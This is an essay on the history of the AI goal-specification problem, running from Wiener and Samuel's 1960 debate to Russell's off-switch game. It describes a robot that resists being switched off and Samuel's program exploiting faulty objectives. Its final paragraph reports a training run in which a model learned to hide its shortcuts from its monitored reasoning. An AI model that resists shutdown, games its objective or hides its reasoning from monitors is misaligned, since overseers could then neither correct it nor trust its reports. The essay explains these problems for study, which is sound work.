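In 1943 Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow had called a machine purposeful if negative feedback steers it towards a goal. They did not ask what happens if people give the machine the wrong goal. Wiener came to this question after the war, through writing about weapons and factories, and made it the subject of a 1960 article in *Science*. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program was Wiener's main example, published a refutation four months later.

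### Missiles and factories

Late in 1946 a Boeing engineer working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of his wartime report on prediction. Wiener refused, and in January 1947 *The Atlantic* printed his letter as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki a scientist could no longer regard handing over information as an innocent act, and that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of militarists. The refusal made little difference to the armed forces, because the government already had the report, MIT's press published it in 1949, and Wiener had found that the method hardly helped gunners.

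In his 1956 autobiography, Wiener recalled deciding to give up secrecy and tell the public as much as he could about the dangers of the new technology. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, he saw that feedback combined with the digital computer would have enormous social effects. He went first to the trade unions. In a passage of *Cybernetics* reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that union officials understood disputes about wages but were unprepared for questions about "the very existence of labor".

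In his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of the demand for purely repetitive factory work. He thought farm labourers would be safer for a while, because they cover a lot of ground and have to deal with varied crops and weather. Factory work changed more slowly than he predicted. Samuel (1981), commenting on another of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, pointed out that hardly anyone then understood how much even the most menial factory job depends on vision. Office work changed sooner than Wiener expected. He had doubted that machines would soon turn speech into writing or translate languages without human help, and computers now do both routinely.

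*The Human Use of Human Beings* also discusses machines that make decisions. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* for *Le Monde*, had imagined a machine that would govern a country by calculating how its citizens were likely to behave. Wiener thought such a machine would have little power of its own, and was more afraid that a few people would use it to control everybody else. In 1952 Wiener still held that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will. Samuel quoted this approvingly in 1981, and had argued something close to it against Wiener in 1960.

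### Machines that outrun their makers

Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 that became an article in *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People concluded from this that they would always be able to control the machines they made. Wiener argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and may therefore be both effective and dangerous.

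Wiener took his evidence from games. The simplest game-playing programs, like the chess program Shannon had proposed, score positions with fixed weights. They play rigidly, so an opponent who finds a trick can use it again. A learning program also analyzes the record of past games and changes its weights to fit the ones it won, so old tricks may stop working. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs of this kind could beat the person who wrote them, though they were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Some of his friends thought a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years, and the Bell Labs machine Belle did so in 1983.

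Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but understanding it might take years, while the machine might finish its task in seconds. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his nerves no longer report the position of his limbs. The operator may have a working switch and not know in time that he should use it. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. By then he has a large stock of bottles he cannot sell.

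Wiener expected that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to practise on war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning them. If the rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country in the process.

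Wiener applied the same idea to processes that take longer than a human life. In science, he wrote, fifty years are like a day in the life of a person, so a scientist sees too little of the process to know whether his work serves the ends he cares about. Wiener inferred that it is not always best to use each new power as fast as possible. He had reached the same conclusion about his own work in 1947.

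### The monkey's paw

Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" to show how a machine could do harm by carrying out its orders. A sergeant-major brings home from India a monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death, and the sergeant-major will not describe what his own wishes brought. His friend takes the paw and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where the friend's son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is sending £200. The friend then wishes for his son's return, and when a ghost knocks at the door, he uses his last wish to send it away.

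The paw does exactly what its owner asks. He doesn't say that his son must come to no harm, because any human listener would take that for granted. A complete wish would have to mention everything else he wanted to keep, and he could never finish the list.

Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot stop must first be certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it". His warning concerns machines that have a badly chosen goal and also cannot be stopped, since an owner who can see what is happening and stop the machine can prevent most of the damage. Wiener did not explain how to make sure of the purpose. The philosopher Richard Taylor had asked in 1950 how anyone could tell which of a machine's many results is its goal, and by 1960 Wiener was asking how the people who set a goal can tell what other results it will bring.

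### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel had a checkers program working in 1952 and, by 1955, one that learned. He demonstrated it on television in February 1956, a few months before he attended the Dartmouth meeting. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion moves a second. His program therefore worked much as Shannon had proposed for chess, usually looking three moves ahead, and up to twenty when pieces were being captured. A move took about 30 seconds.

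The program scored each position with a weighted sum. The difference in pieces always counted, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. The rest of the score came from 16 other terms, such as freedom of movement, which the program picked from Samuel's list of 38. Samuel did not know the right weights, or even whether some of the terms should count for or against a player.

The program found the weights by comparing its own scores. A score calculated by looking further ahead is usually more reliable, so the program tried to make the score of a position agree with the one it calculated a move later by looking ahead. Suppose that freedom of movement adds 6 points to a position and control of the centre subtracts 2, for a total of 4. After the next pair of moves, the program looks ahead and gets 9. The difference between the later score and the first is positive, which matches the sign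 of the freedom of movement term but not that of the centre control term. For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the term's sign and the sign of this difference. The term with the highest correlation received the largest weight, and the others received weights smaller by factors of two. If one term had a correlation of 0.5 and another 0.2, a ratio of 2.5, the first received four times the weight of the second. A term whose correlation became negative changed sign, and a term that kept ranking last went back to the reserve list.

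The program practiced mostly by playing against itself, using two copies that Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted its weights. When Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to force it to try something different.

Alpha won 16 of its first 28 games and lost 12. It played extremely poorly in the first seven. Fairly good amateurs who tried the program between the 15th and 21st games called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end others described it as better than average. It still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner. Samuel reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine time were enough for the program to play better than its author, but it was far from the level of the masters.

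Samuel also met a problem that Wiener would have recognised. In early trials, the program compared scores from before and after a change of weights as if the weights had not changed, and the weights began to swing back and forth. Samuel likened this to the instability that a long delay causes in an electrical feedback loop.

In 1988 Richard Sutton generalised Samuel's learning method and called it temporal-difference learning. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used it to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best human players.

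### Samuel's refutation

Samuel wrote in *Science* in September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, its output contains only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

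The last alternative would not have troubled Wiener much, since he had taken a similar view of people in his reply to Taylor. He also did not need to deny Samuel's main claim, because neither the monkey's paw in Jacobs's story nor the bottle factory has a will. Wiener and Samuel agreed that a machine carries out what its makers give it, but disagreed about whether the makers can know what they have given it.

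Someone who writes down the axioms of arithmetic has in a sense put in every theorem that follows from them, but does not know most of those theorems. Samuel had likewise put in everything his program needed to beat him, but could not have said beforehand how it would do so. If "put in" means only that the result follows from the rules, Samuel was right, but his claim gives no assurance that the result will be acceptable.

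Samuel's own paper of the year before describes several cases in which an instruction did not produce what he meant, or would not have.

| What Samuel asked for | What went wrong, or would have | Samuel's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a winning position | With two kings against one, every move keeps the win, so the program need never finish the game | Reduce the score slightly for each move that the win lies away |
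| Make each score agree with later ones | A score that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, would agree perfectly | Always include the difference in pieces |
| Learn from every surprise | Opponents' blunders taught the program wrong lessons | Make smaller changes after good surprises than after bad ones |
| Treat a lead in pieces as good | With the sign reversed, the program would only get better at losing | None, since the programmer has to fix the sign |

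Samuel foresaw the trouble with the number of squares and described it in a note. He found some of the other faults only when the program played badly. A programming error also stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights during part of the second series of tests, and he could not say exactly how much this affected the results. In all of this the program was following its instructions, including the mistaken ones, and not a will of its own.

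Samuel could correct these faults because he could watch one game after another, change the program and start again, and because losing a game of checkers did no harm. Wiener overstated his case when he wrote that learning machines "most definitely escape" from the completely effective control of their makers. Samuel could not predict his program's moves, but he could still control it, since he could restore its earlier settings by hand whenever he liked.

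Samuel's objection is stronger against another argument in Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A clever slave resists because he has interests of his own. If a machine has none, as Samuel held, the comparison gives no reason to expect it to resist.

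Neither man changed his mind. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), published the year he died, Wiener wrote that the evaluation of human purposes belongs with ethics. In March 1981 Samuel drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's early papers, and accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought events had shown that Wiener's fears were largely unjustified, and that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Samuel was right that people are responsible for what they ask machines to do, but Wiener had never denied this. Wiener had warned about machines too fast for people to stop in time, so the good record of computers that people could stop did not test his warning.

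### Stuart Russell and the off switch

AI researchers paid the warning little attention for decades because their programs controlled almost nothing. Interest returned with the debate about machines more capable than people. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, notes how strongly Wiener's passages about war games and the sorcerer's apprentice overlap with that debate. The best-known advocate of his argument is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose and criticises the usual practice of building machines to pursue an objective that people fix in advance.

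In a 2014 comment on the website Edge, Russell gave a mathematical reason why a machine could act like the monkey's paw. People care about many quantities, but any objective they write down usually mentions only some of them, as the father's wish mentioned £200 but not his son. A machine that finds the best solution for the written objective will often push the other quantities to extremes, because doing so doesn't worsen its result on that objective.

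He also answers Samuel's point about the will. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Its resistance is one of Samuel's subsidiary intentions, since it follows from the programmer's goal even though the programmer did not want it. A machine can therefore behave like Wiener's slave without having interests of its own.

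Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from human behaviour. He and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel analysed a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. The expected value is +2 if the robot acts without asking and 0 if it switches itself off. If it proposes the action and lets the owner switch it off, the owner will allow the good action and prevent the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or +6. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner control the switch. Even if the owner decides wrongly one time in five, asking is worth +4.

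A robot that is certain the action is good has no such reason. It values acting at 10, and asking an owner who errs one time in five at only 8. The argument depends on the robot staying uncertain and on the owner's real wishes being among those it considers possible. The robot also has to wait for an answer, which a machine that aims a gun cannot always do, so Russell's proposal deals better with Wiener's worry about purposes than with his worry about speed.

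Developers still train most AI systems with rewards based on measures that people have written. The Google safety report introduced in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, so the penalty had mainly taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts.
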